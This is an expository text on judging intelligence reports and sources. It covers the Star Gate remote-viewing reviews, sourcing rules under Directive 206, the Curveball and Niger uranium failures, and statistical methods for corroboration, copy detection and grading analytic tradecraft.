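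Organisation C's average accuracy score was 1.2 points better than Organisation B's, and its average value score was 0.5 points better. Belief in parapsychology may explain part of the gap. B's raters were mostly sceptical. C's analysts were sceptical too, but their chief was a believer and had the final say over their scores. Letters from the Defense Intelligence Agency suggest that C was Joint Task Force Five and that B was its counterpart in Florida, Joint Task Force Four, which received the agency's *Star Gate Project(s) (94-267-0), (94-268-0) and (94-269-0)*.

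The reviewer attributed the gap partly to belief, reasoning that the two organisations had similar targets. The interviews make this less certain, because they suggest that B's tasks may have been harder. Most of B's tasks were about future events, such as the time and place of a meeting, whereas most of C's called for a description of a person, place or thing. C's chief said that the viewers did better on past events than on predictions. The DIA could have separated the two explanations by sending the same answers to both organisations.

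Organisation D gave the best accuracy scores, including five of the 13 scores of 1. Its tasks concerned matters such as North Korea's leadership and military capabilities, which were widely reported in the summer of 1994. One *Tasking Sheet* (1994) from June described the target as a country and asked for its intentions. A viewer who knew which organisation was asking and followed the news could probably have guessed the country. One answer to this task got a 1 for accuracy and a 4 for value, which makes sense for a true statement that the user could have read in a newspaper.

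Knowing who was asking also changed which claims the viewers could safely make. The reviewer gives the example of a claim that the target takes part in financial transactions, which would be true of almost anyone of interest to an organisation investigating money laundering. The base rate for such a claim should therefore be calculated from that organisation's usual targets. When the chief of Organisation C praised the viewers for including something accurate in every report, he was unaware that they knew who was asking.

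Finally, the scale set no minimum share of an answer that had to be right, so the raters could give credit for whichever fragments fitted. A long, loosely connected answer gave them many chances to find a match, and the wrong parts did not lower its rating.

After reading the raters' comments, the reviewer discounted nine of the 13 top accuracy scores. Five came from Organisation D's newsworthy topics and three from Organisation A, where the comments didn't support the scores. The ninth was for an answer its rater had called vague but probably correct. The remaining four all came from Organisation C, where the believer had the final say.

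### What the users said

In July and August 1995 the reviewer interviewed users from every organisation except D. The users had tried Star Gate because it was free and their problems were very hard, and they admitted to "grasping at straws". They had found some accurate statements, but none specific enough to be of substantial value.

The notes of the interview with B, *Star Gate Operational User Interview* (1995), record that the organisation never acted on the information. Viewers contradicted one another on the same task, and their answers contained known errors. One drawing resembled a known vessel, but there was too little information to act on.

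Organisation E asked for help with a suspected spy in four linked tasks, revealing a little more each time and eventually the suspect's name. The viewers never mentioned the large money transfers that the user knew the suspect was making. Much of what they said was clearly wrong, so the user could not tell which of the rest to believe. He told the interviewer that nothing had been specific enough to be of value. Yet the table gives one of these answers a value score of 2 ("high value") and an accuracy score of 6 ("unsure"), and the user was still very positive about the programme. But he never sent his surveillance team anywhere because of a viewer's report, which is stronger evidence about the reports' usefulness than his enthusiasm or that one high score.

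Only the chief of Organisation C claimed that the reports had been useful. His staff had put some of the viewers' information into packages for officers in the field, but nobody had recorded whether it was accurate or whether anyone had used it. The missing records leave open the possibility that a report affected an operation. The chief said he would pay for the service, but his managers would not fund it without better evidence.

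### How to repair the ratings

The reviewer recommended defining the scores clearly and having several independent raters judge each task. This would reveal disagreements like the one over Organisation D's task. It would not remove a bias the raters all shared, so they would also need to work without seeing the site or knowing which viewer wrote the answer.

The reviewer also proposed mixing in targets whose details the organisation already knew. The task sheet would have to reveal nothing about them, and the topic could not be in the news. Another check would have been to compare old forecasts with later events. The viewers had made these forecasts about the Middle East between October 1990 and January 1991, and about North Korea in 1994. The reviewer left this comparison for a later study.

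Another proposal was to make the targets more specific. The reviewer cited the higher scores on the more specific North Korean tasks as evidence. But the reviewer had already discounted those scores because of the news coverage, so the scores can't show that specific questions produce better answers. Specific questions are still worth asking because their answers are easier to check.

The most useful proposal was to score everything a viewer wrote as relevant, irrelevant or undeterminable. An organisation could then weigh the useful information against the work of sorting through the rest. An analyst who can't recognise a wrong statement may spend days trying to confirm it.

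The researchers who studied remote viewing in the laboratory already had a way of scoring whole answers. May, Utts, Humphrey and colleagues (1990), in *Advances in Remote-Viewing Analysis*, defined "accuracy" as the share of the target material that the viewer described correctly, and "reliability" as the share of the viewer's description that was correct. These correspond to recall and precision. Multiplying them gives a score that the researchers called the figure of merit:

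Figure of merit = accuracy × reliability

Suppose that viewer 079 made 12 statements, and that six of them matched a file containing 20 facts about the target. His accuracy would be 6/20, or 30 per cent, and his reliability 6/12, or 50 per cent. The figure of merit would be 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. If he padded his answer with 12 more statements and only one of them matched, his accuracy would rise to 35 per cent, but his reliability would fall to 29 per cent and the figure of merit would drop to about 0.10.

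The method also allows for partial matches. Coders rate from 0 to 1 how strongly each feature is present in the target and, separately, in the description, and the smaller rating counts as the match. The researchers tried this on six remote viewings and found that the results agreed well with the opinions of 37 independent analysts.

Adding this score to the Star Gate forms would not have been enough. The method requires a full description of the target, which an organisation seldom has for a real intelligence target. A vague answer could also score well against almost any target, so an evaluator would have to compare its score for the true target with its scores for several decoys. In the figure of merit, as in precision and recall, a suspect's hair colour would count as much as the location of his next meeting unless someone weighted the details by importance.

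### The 1995 review and its critics

The CIA had the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a non-profit research organisation, review both the laboratory work and the operations. Its panel looked at about 80 publications. In a typical recent experiment, a viewer described a photograph from *National Geographic* without having seen it. A judge who did not know which photograph was the target then used the description to try to pick it out from a set of pictures, usually five.

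The panel's two main experts were Jessica Utts, a statistician who had published favourable articles on the paranormal, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist and sceptic. They agreed that viewers had scored more hits than chance could plausibly explain, but disagreed over what this showed. Utts concluded that psychic functioning was well established by the standards of other sciences. She argued that other laboratories had found effects of a similar size and that methodological flaws could not account for them. In her view, researchers should stop looking for proof and study how the effect worked.

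Hyman conceded that the newest experiments had avoided the obvious flaws of earlier ones, and that he could not identify a specific mistake that explained the results. But he thought the experiments were too recent for anyone to have found their hidden flaws, and he wanted independent laboratories to repeat them. He also objected that parapsychologists define a psychic effect by ruling out every normal explanation, so an unexplained statistical result doesn't show that a psychic effect occurred.

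Mumford and colleagues sided mostly with Hyman. The experiments had used the same viewers, judge and photographs, so nobody could separate their effects, and nobody had tested whether different judges would agree. If the experimenters chose the photographs at random and the judge didn't know which one was the target, neither a lenient judge nor a popular type of picture should have produced extra hits. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the procedures worked as intended, which another laboratory with its own judge and pictures could help to settle. Utts's case would also have been more persuasive from someone less involved in the research, since she co-authored the laboratory's scoring method.

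Even if Utts was right, the effect could be useless to an intelligence agency. Suppose judges matched descriptions to the correct photograph in 30 of 100 trials, when chance would give 20. Luck alone would produce a result at least that good only about 1 per cent of the time, so a scientist would be right to take an interest. But an officer who used these matches to choose among five warehouses would still search the wrong one 70 per cent of the time. That might be worth something if searches were easy, but the officer would already need a short list of warehouses to use the method at all.

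AIR based its case against the operations mainly on the interviews and ratings. It concluded that the reports were vague, inconsistent and often wrong in their specifics, and that nobody had used one to guide an operation. It therefore recommended against using remote viewing for intelligence.

In a 1996 commentary in the Journal of Scientific Exploration, Edwin May, the physicist who had led the laboratory research, accused the CIA of deciding the outcome in advance by leaving out successful experiments and operations, failing to interview important participants and ignoring earlier Pentagon reviews. He also criticised AIR for starting from a negative report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. David Goslin, AIR's president, who co-wrote the 1995 review, had overseen the work on that report, which weakens AIR's claim to be neutral.

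May's complaint about the operations is partly justified. The 40 rated tasks were at most a fifth of those received since 1986, and nearly all came from a single year. The DIA had earlier assessed its operations since 1986 in a *Special Report, Sun Streak Evaluation*, which covered a predecessor of Star Gate. AIR's statement that nobody had ever used the reports was too broad, since its own interviews covered only recent users and one of them had sent the viewers' information into the field. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these users could not identify any operation that had benefited from the reports.

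However, a list of earlier successes would not answer the objection to the ratings. If each answer had a 1 in 50 chance of strikingly matching its target by luck, 200 tasks with one answer each would produce about four striking matches. To show that the programme had been useful, May would have needed all the requests and answers, including the failures, and records of what the users did because of the answers.

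## Rules for attributing claims to several sources

Star Gate's staff often gave the same task to more than one viewer, and users had to make sense of answers that sometimes contradicted one another. Analysts with better sources have the same problem. A finished assessment may draw on dozens of reports, some of which repeat others, and an evaluator who wants to learn from it has to work out where each claim came from.

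Attributing a claim to several sources means saying which sources support it, so that readers can judge the evidence, and dividing credit or blame among the sources, so that the agency can decide whom to pay and whom to drop. The two tasks can give different results for the same source. For example, the driver's report supports the claim that the warehouse is guarded, but it earns him little credit because the agency already had the satellite photograph.

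### Citing sources under Directive 206

American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, when they cite sources. The current version dates from January 2015 and replaced one from 2007. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives* also lists a companion standard from December 2024, which Federal News Network says covers public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

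Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they name a source in the text or rely on one for a specific judgment, estimate, alternative view or confidence level. The endnote identifies who produced the information and when, and lets a reader with the right clearance retrieve it. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not just to show how much they read.

An endnote helps a reader find a source but gives little information about its quality. Analysts therefore add a source descriptor, a short account of anything that affects the source's credibility, such as access, motives, expertise, possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deception. For the driver, it might read "a delivery driver with a good record on road traffic, who has not seen inside the crates". An analyst who substantially changes the descriptor in the original intelligence report has to say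 so and explain why.

The source summary statement should describe the sources as a whole, including their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the key judgments, and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another. The directive's definition of a source includes a person, a document and even a passage, so one man and each of his reports all count as sources. An analyst could therefore cite ten reports from the same man in ten endnotes without breaking the endnote rules. The summary statement is the part most likely to show that those reports came from one person, but ODNI only "strongly encourages" it.

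Agencies remove the sourcing from versions they release to the public, so outsiders can't check the sourcing. In an emergency, they can send out an assessment without full sourcing, but they must reissue it with the sources within 30 days. They keep the fully sourced version on file, and an evaluator with access can use it years later.

### Claims that a simple citation would misrepresent

Some claims are supported only by two sources taken together. Suppose the driver reports crates stamped K7 in the warehouse, and a captured packing list shows that K7 is a missile guidance unit. Both sources are needed to support the claim that the warehouse holds missile guidance units, so the analyst has to explain in the text why each is relevant. Otherwise, a reader who sees two endnotes will probably assume that each source confirms the claim on its own, when the argument fails if either one is wrong.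 If the driver has a 0.9 chance of having read the stamp correctly and the list has a 0.8 chance of being right, the chance that both are right is only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, assuming that their errors are unrelated.

When a claim has been relayed, analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If a barman passes on what a driver told him, the endnote should cite the driver. If only the barman's version is available, analysts should note in the descriptor that he heard it from someone else.

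When sources conflict, the analyst should cite both sides. Suppose a packer who has never met the driver, but is equally accurate, reports that the warehouse holds no missile parts. He would say this with a probability of 0.2 if the parts were there and 0.8 if they weren't, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. This cancels the driver's report and returns the probability that the parts are there from 0.5 to 0.2. If the analyst cited only the driver, her readers would still think the probability was 0.5.

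The directive has no procedure for resolving conflicts. Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues, in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, consider how software might resolve them using NATO's letter-and-number grades. If an A2 report contradicts an E5 report, the software should not simply accept both, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. They also suggest that if two sources make the same claim, each graded A2, the claim could be raised to A1. This is risky, because under the NATO wording they quote, officers use a 2 when they can't guarantee that the source is independent. Both reports could come from one person, and the software would then mark that person's claim as confirmed.

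An analyst may draw a conclusion that none of her sources states. If she infers from the guards and the night-time trucks that the warehouse holds missile parts, she must cite the reports she relied on and should make clear that the conclusion is hers. Directive 203, on analytic standards, separately requires analysts to distinguish reported information from their own judgments.

### Why a second report may add nothing

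Corroboration is support for a claim from a source that doesn't depend on the first one. The driver's report raised the probability of claim 3, that the warehouse holds missile parts, to 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. If the packer independently reports missile parts too, with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.8. But if the barman is just repeating the driver, he would make the same report whether or not the parts were there, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

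Analysts often can't tell whether a new source is repeating an earlier one or has his own information. Suppose it is equally likely that a new source is repeating the driver or has his own information, which would be as accurate as the packer's. Given what the driver said, the new source would report missile parts with a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if they were there, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if they weren't.

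| The second report | Likelihood ratio | Probability of missile parts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 0.8 |
| Even chance of being a repeat | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| A repeat | 1 | 0.5 |

Double counting quickly produces false certainty. An analyst who treated the driver's report and four repeats of it as five independent reports would calculate a probability of 0.996, when the correct figure was still 0.5.

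Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources* defines independence as the absence of information passing between the sources. By this definition, one source can cause another to talk without making the second account dependent on the first. For example, investigators might tell a witness that a colleague has broken their oath of silence, but not what the colleague said. Whatever the witness then reveals is still his own information.

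Tucker recommends tracing each account back through its chain of sources to see whether the chains ever met. Sources who are hostile to each other are less likely to have shared information, and phone records may show whether two people were in contact. Differences in style and technical knowledge, and even some contradictions, can suggest separate origins, though a careful deceiver may plant them.

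The number of sources needed to confirm a claim depends on how easily they could agree by chance. Ulicny and colleagues describe a military data standard that grades information by whether one, two or three independent sources confirm it. Tucker shows why no fixed number suits every claim. If two people separately guess a seven-digit code, the chance that they give the same number is one in ten million, so when two sources do match, a third is hardly needed. If the question has only two equally likely answers, two guessers will agree half the time, and it takes eight for the chance that they all agree to fall below 1 per cent. (Tucker says seven, but the calculation he uses for the code gives eight.) Collectors therefore have good reason to ask for details. Two sources who give the same serial number for a crate are more convincing than two who say that it contains "something military".

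Detail from a single source doesn't have this effect, because no other source has matched it. Before any evidence is considered, a more detailed story is less likely to be true, since more things have to be right.

Sources who share a motive can also agree without any contact. The losing side in a civil war wants foreign help, so its members tend to tell foreign governments that the enemy is weak and an invasion would be easy. Tucker cites the Maronite sources who assured Israeli intelligence before the 1982 invasion of Lebanon that Israel's troops would be welcomed as liberators. Ten such sources who had never spoken to one another would still have said much the same thing, even if it was false.

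### Curveball

The WMD Commission's 2005 report describes an American assessment whose readers couldn't see how few sources it had. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball" claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. Germany's intelligence service handled him and passed his information to the DIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA sent almost 100 of his reports to other agencies. In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources.

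Three other people had each supplied only one report of mobile facilities. One, an asylum seeker, took back his story a year after the estimate. Another, who was connected with an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, was already known to be a fabricator. The DIA had warned about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts started using it again in July. That left one report, about fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

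Much of the other material that seemed to support Curveball didn't bear on his claim about weapons work. At a CIA meeting in December 2002, an operations officer argued that it showed only that he had been to the site he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She also suspected that he could have learned some of what he knew from public sources. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile plants supposedly took, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had built it to deceive them. After the invasion, Curveball saw photographs of two captured trailers and said that parts of them resembled the plants he had described. His recognition could not corroborate his own story, and investigators later found that the trailers were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen.

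Nobody had properly checked the man himself. The Germans wouldn't let the Americans question him, and the DIA's collectors saw their job as passing on his reports and left it to analysts to judge him. The analysts could say only whether his story was technically plausible. The estimate called him "credible" in this sense, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean he was reliable. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. By then travel records had shown he was outside Iraq when he claimed to have been at the scene of a fatal accident. The agency withdrew his reports that May.

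Removing each source in turn and checking what evidence remained would have exposed the problem. An aide to the CIA's deputy director told the commission that he had recognised in December 2002 that, without Curveball, the assessment had one other human source "but not much more". Yet the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans had assumed that other reporting supported the claim, and said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". The problem also affected other judgments. An analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times said that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons was based on the confidence about its biological ones. A list of sources for the chemical judgment might therefore have omitted Curveball even though the judgment partly depended on him.

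Directive 206 came later. Its descriptors and summary statement could have shown readers how much depended on one man whom the Americans had been unable to question, but not that he was lying. The commission thought the main cause of the failure was the analysts' strong belief that Iraq had such weapons, and a citation rule does little to change such a belief.

Tucker thinks that if agencies had traced the testimony about Iraq's weapons, they would probably have found that it led back to political organisations in the West. The commission's findings suggest a simpler explanation for the claims about biological weapons, most of which traced back to one man, Curveball, who probably wanted asylum. The CIA found no evidence that any organisation had directed him, and sources connected with the Iraqi National Congress had a negligible effect on the overall assessments.

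### Uranium from Niger

The claim that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger is a clearer case of circular reporting, in which one claim returns through several channels and analysts mistake the repetition for corroboration. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports on the subject, one of which contained what was said to be the exact text of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the same deal. Anyone who knew of both might have thought the documents confirmed the earlier reports.

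The following February, American officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that two streams of reporting suggested that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, though they couldn't confirm the reports. The IAEA immediately recognised the documents as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the foreign service's original reports were based on the forged documents, and recalled all three reports. *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes an unnamed American intelligence official as saying that it was "the same bad information coming in different doors".

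Some of the other evidence had a separate origin. A former prime minister of Niger said that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, and that he had taken this to mean uranium. But he let the matter drop and knew of no contract, so his account was evidence for Iraqi interest in uranium and against a deal. Most analysts still thought it made the original reports more credible. The British government also claimed that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and the Butler Review accepted that this claim rested on other intelligence. The forgery therefore discredits the reported agreement but does not show that Iraq never asked for uranium. After recalling the reports, the CIA no longer thought its other evidence was enough to conclude that Iraq had even looked for uranium abroad.

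Recalling a false report doesn't correct the assessments that used it. In 2005 the commission found that agencies still could not electronically track which finished papers had relied on which sources.

### Dividing the credit

An agency that knows where its claims came from can start to divide credit among its sources. In the earlier example, the user lost 10 by searching a warehouse and gained 30 if he found missile parts. Access to the driver was worth 1.6 per warehouse. Now suppose the agency also has the packer, who is as accurate as the driver and independent of him, and the barman, who repeats whatever the driver says.

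A user who relies on the driver and the packer searches a warehouse only when both report missile parts. If 20 of 100 warehouses hold missile parts, both sources report them at an average of 12.8 of those 20 and 3.2 of the other 80. The 16 searches cost 160 and gain 384, for a profit of 224, or 2.24 per warehouse, and adding the barman does not increase it.

The table compares four ways of dividing the 2.24. The last uses the Shapley value, which gives each source the average amount it adds to the others.

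| Rule | Driver | Barman | Packer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the first reporter | 2.24 | 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Equal shares (rounded) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| Full credit to each | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 6.72 |
| Shapley value | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.24 |

The agency calculates each source's Shapley value by averaging how much the source adds across every possible order of arrival. If the driver comes before the packer, he adds 1.6 and the packer adds the remaining 0.64. If the packer comes first, the amounts are reversed, so each averages 1.12. The barman adds nothing in any order, because he has nothing to report until the driver has spoken.

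Giving all the credit to the first reporter encourages speed, which is useful when a warning is urgent. But it also encourages sources to report rumours first, and it gives nobody a reason to check an existing claim. The packer would get nothing, although he cuts wasted searches from 16 per 100 warehouses to about 3.

Equal shares encourage people to get their names onto a report. The barman earns as much as the packer for much less work, and every extra name reduces what the others receive. Sources and collectors therefore have a reason to keep their information from colleagues who might want a share.

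Giving every contributor full credit encourages sharing and corroboration, because nobody loses by helping a colleague, but it encourages repetition just as much. The credits in the example add up to three times what the information was worth, which makes them a poor basis for a budget. According to a technical specification from ODNI, one purpose of recording citations is to let collectors analyse how often analysts use their data. Simply counting citations would have a similar effect to giving everyone full credit, because a repeated report would get the same credit as an independent one.

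The Shapley value rewards a source for supplying something that the others can't, but only if the agency knows who copied whom. If the agency thought that the barman had his own information, it would credit him with 1.6 whenever he came first in the imaginary order. Over the six possible orders, the driver and the barman would average 0.64 each and the packer 0.96. Together the driver and his friend the barman would get 1.28, more than the 1.12 that the driver earned alone, and the packer's share would fall by the difference. Adding more friends would increase their combined share further.

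The rule also requires a value for every combination of sources. Three sources have eight combinations (including none), and ten have 1,024. An agency can seldom say what even one combination would have been worth. It would make sense to try the calculation for a few expensive sources and otherwise count citations after removing repeats.

Blame, however, doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If the driver invented the missile parts, the barman claimed to have seen them himself, and the analyst counted two sources without asking how either man knew, all three are at fault. The driver's guilt doesn't make the analyst's mistake any smaller. The evaluator should record each failure separately, since the agency will need a different remedy for each.

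### Estimating accuracy and truth together

An agency could also weight its sources by their accuracy, but it usually can't measure accuracy without knowing the truth. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both from the sources' answers alone. They illustrated it with anaesthetists who had judged whether patients were fit for an operation, where nobody had the correct answers. The method repeats two calculations:

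1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how accurate each source is by comparing its answers with the current guess.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate sources.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

The original version estimates a separate error rate for each kind of answer, so it can detect a source who often reports missile parts where there are none but rarely misses real ones. A version with one accuracy figure per source is easier to follow. Suppose a driver, a packer and a guard each say whether ten warehouses hold missile parts, and about half of such warehouses do. All three agree on four warehouses. The guard disagrees with the other two on four more, the driver on one and the packer on one.

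The driver and the packer each agree with the majority 90 per cent of the time, and the guard 60 per cent. If these figures are used as their accuracies, the majority has a 98 per cent chance of being right where the guard was outvoted, but only a 60 per cent chance where the driver or the packer was. Recalculating the accuracies with these probabilities gives 89 per cent for the driver and the packer and 52 per cent for the guard. After more rounds the guard's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. A majority vote would have let him settle the two cases in which the driver and the packer disagreed, but the algorithm leaves both at 50 per cent, which better reflects the evidence.

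Tucker considers it a fallacy to revise an estimate of a source's reliability because the source agrees or disagrees with others, but this is too strong as a general rule. If sources make their mistakes independently and most are better than chance, accurate sources will agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones, and the algorithm can use that pattern. Tucker is right, however, that an opponent can create agreement by sending the same lie through several sources.

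The method can fail badly if the barman replaces the guard. Suppose the driver is guessing and is right about five of the ten warehouses, the barman repeats all the driver's answers, and the packer is right about nine. The driver and the barman always form the majority, so the algorithm starts by rating both of them 100 per cent accurate. The packer, the only good source, agrees with them about half the time and is therefore rated about 50 per cent accurate, no better than someone guessing. Further rounds change nothing, because the algorithm already gives every majority answer a probability of 100 per cent.

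### Detecting copies

In 2009 the computer scientists Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava published a method for dealing with websites that copy one another's errors. They tested it on online bookshops' lists of authors. The method relies on the fact that two good sources will often give the same right answer independently, but will seldom make the same mistake.

Suppose sources are asked who manages a warehouse, and there are ten equally likely wrong names. Each source is right 80 per cent of the time. A copier takes 80 per cent of his answers from another source and reaches the rest independently. The chance that two independent sources give the same wrong name is 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.004. If one copies the other, the chance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.161.

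| The two answers | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same and right | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same and wrong | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

If the analyst initially put the chance of copying at 10 per cent, one shared mistake would raise it to about 82 per cent, while one shared right answer would raise it only to about 12 per cent.

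The algorithm combines this test with the estimates of truth and accuracy. It starts with a guess at the right answers, calculates the chance that each source is copying from another, and reduces the weight of likely copiers. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the barman copies from the driver, and copiers copy 80 per cent of their answers, the barman's vote counts for 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 of a full vote. The algorithm then recalculates the right answers and the accuracies, and repeats the process.

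The test is much weaker on yes-or-no questions. There is only one way to be wrong, so the likelihood ratio for a shared mistake falls from 40 to about 4. The test is also weaker when one mistake is especially easy to make. If 90 per cent of the people who get the manager's name wrong choose the same well-known colonel, the ratio is about 5. An analyst who still used 40 would accuse honest sources of copying.

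A harder problem is that the algorithm has to identify which shared answers are wrong. In the barman's case, it begins by treating the driver's answers as correct, so the mistakes the two men share look like right answers. If it rates both men 100 per cent accurate, their agreement is no evidence of copying, because two perfect sources would always agree. It does a little better if it starts with everyone rated 80 per cent accurate. Ten agreements would then raise the chance of copying from 10 to about 41 per cent, but the two men would still outvote the packer.

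Sources can also share an error without any copying. If Colonel Tarn leaves dummy missiles in the yard, the driver, the packer and a satellite will all report missiles, and the algorithm will rate all three as accurate. (AI models trained on similar data can share errors in much the same way.) More reports from people who have seen the yard won't help. The agency needs someone who can look inside a missile, or other questions whose answers it already knows.

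## Evaluating reports when the truth never arrives

Often nobody can look inside the missile, and no later event shows what it was. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes how agencies tried to measure their accuracy anyway. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It classed 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". A forecast with no end date can stay in that last group for ever. The reviewers admitted that they had sometimes worded their judgments vaguely enough to leave a wide margin of error. The count also left out the committee's worst failures, because the committee had not foreseen the Berlin blockade of 1948 or the North Korean attack of 1950 at all.

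American officials began similar "validity studies" in the 1950s but never managed to calculate what share of the judgments were correct. Vague wording was part of the problem, and the Canadian forecasts show that analysts can avoid much of it. But the officials often couldn't find out what a foreign government had decided, even afterwards, and clearer wording would not have solved that problem.

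An evaluator who cannot easily check a report's accuracy can grade its reasoning, look for contradictions, pay sources in a way that rewards honesty, or check a few claims at great expense.

### The nine tradecraft standards

American agencies grade reasoning against Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine "tradecraft" standards. The short names below are the ones officials use, according to Bishop's *Benchmarking Best Practices* (2024).

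| Standard | What a report should do | In the warehouse report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Say that the driver has not seen inside the crates |
| 2. Uncertainty | Express and explain doubts about the main judgments | Say how likely missile parts are, and why |
| 3. Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Say whether anyone saw missile parts or the analyst inferred them |
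| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Consider that the crates might hold pumps |
| 5. Relevance | Address what matters to the user | Explain what a shipment would mean for the navy |
| 6. Logic | Argue clearly and logically | Show why guards and night-time trucks suggest missiles |
| 7. Consistency | Explain any change from earlier judgments | Mention last year's report that the warehouse was empty |
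| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments possible | State clearly what the warehouse holds |
| 9. Visual | Use pictures where they help | Include a map of the port |

ODNI's graders take a random sample of reports from all the agencies each year. They score each report on each standard from 0 to 3, for poor, fair, good and excellent. Two graders work separately and then agree on a joint score, which a third grader reviews. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a similar board, whose graders come from outside the author's division. This makes them more independent, but they may know little about the subject and so have to judge the argument mostly by its form.

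The accuracy standard has its own three levels: unclear, conditioned and unconditioned. These describe how an analyst worded a judgment, not whether it was true. "The warehouse holds missile parts" is clear and has no conditions, so it would get the best label, "unconditioned", even if the warehouse actually held pumps. The directive's text supports this reading, since it tells analysts to do their best with the information available, not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, and to make sure readers receive the intended message.

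Riehle writes that ODNI leaves the accuracy standard out of its normal grading because accuracy is so hard to determine. ODNI has estimated accuracy separately on request. A report on the Office of Naval Intelligence, declassified in 2016, found that 87 per cent of forward-looking judgments across the agencies "tested accurate", compared with about 56 per cent of the naval office's products. The same report classed 45 per cent of all judgments as "unclear", so graders would have struggled to test those against events.

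### Whether graders agree

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, point out that the case for the directive depends on three assumptions: that graders apply the standards consistently, that high scores go to good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments.

To test consistency, Marcoci's team had 15 people grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The graders were humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays, and they practised with the official scale for two hours. They used eight of the nine standards, leaving out consistency with earlier reports because there were none.

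The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from the graders. They calculated it for one grader's scores and for the average scores of groups of graders.

| Graders whose scores are averaged | Intraclass correlation | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
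| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

A score from one grader therefore reflected the grader, or chance, more than the report. Averaging helps because harsh and lenient graders partly cancel out, although it can't remove a bias all the graders share. Removing the standard on visual information raised the figure for three graders from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of graders.

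ODNI's use of three graders looks sensible in light of this, but its first two graders discuss their scores, whereas the researchers averaged scores from people who had not conferred. Discussion might correct a misreading, or the more confident grader might prevail. Professional graders also have more experience than the postgraduates had, but the reports they grade are harder to assess, because real intelligence problems never come with all the necessary facts.

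Tim van Gelder, who worked on the same research project, doubts that the scale measures the right thing even when graders agree. Riehle quotes his warning that a tired or bored grader may resort to "box-ticking", looking for superficial signs that a report meets a standard. The 15 graders had similar complaints. One thought the scale rewarded reports just for having headings and separating information. Another had given a high score to a report that didn't answer the question. An analyst who gave a probability without explaining it could also score higher than one who tried to explain it and made a mistake.

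Some of van Gelder's other objections concern the standards themselves. The sourcing standard also covers methods, so a grader has to give a single score to a report that describes its sources well and its methods badly. The standards on alternatives and logic overlap, because an argument for the best explanation has to compare that explanation with the alternatives.

The scale also has no rule for combining the scores. If a manager adds up the scores for the eight standards that have numbers, a report with hopeless logic can still get 21 out of 24. If he multiplies them, a report without a picture may get zero. Van Gelder prefers a suggestion by Mark Burgman, one of the researchers, that a report be rated excellent overall only if its logic is excellent and everything else is at least good. This seems right for logic, though someone would still have to decide how much a missing picture matters.

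### Whether a high grade predicts accuracy

Marcoci and colleagues compared graders' scores with experts' ratings to test whether high scores go to good reasoning. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduates scored 27 reports without any training. Agreement among graders was 0.29, and their scores correlated at 0.29 with the experts' ratings. In the second, 36 other postgraduates first practised on another report for 45 minutes. Agreement among three graders and correlation with the experts both rose to 0.61.

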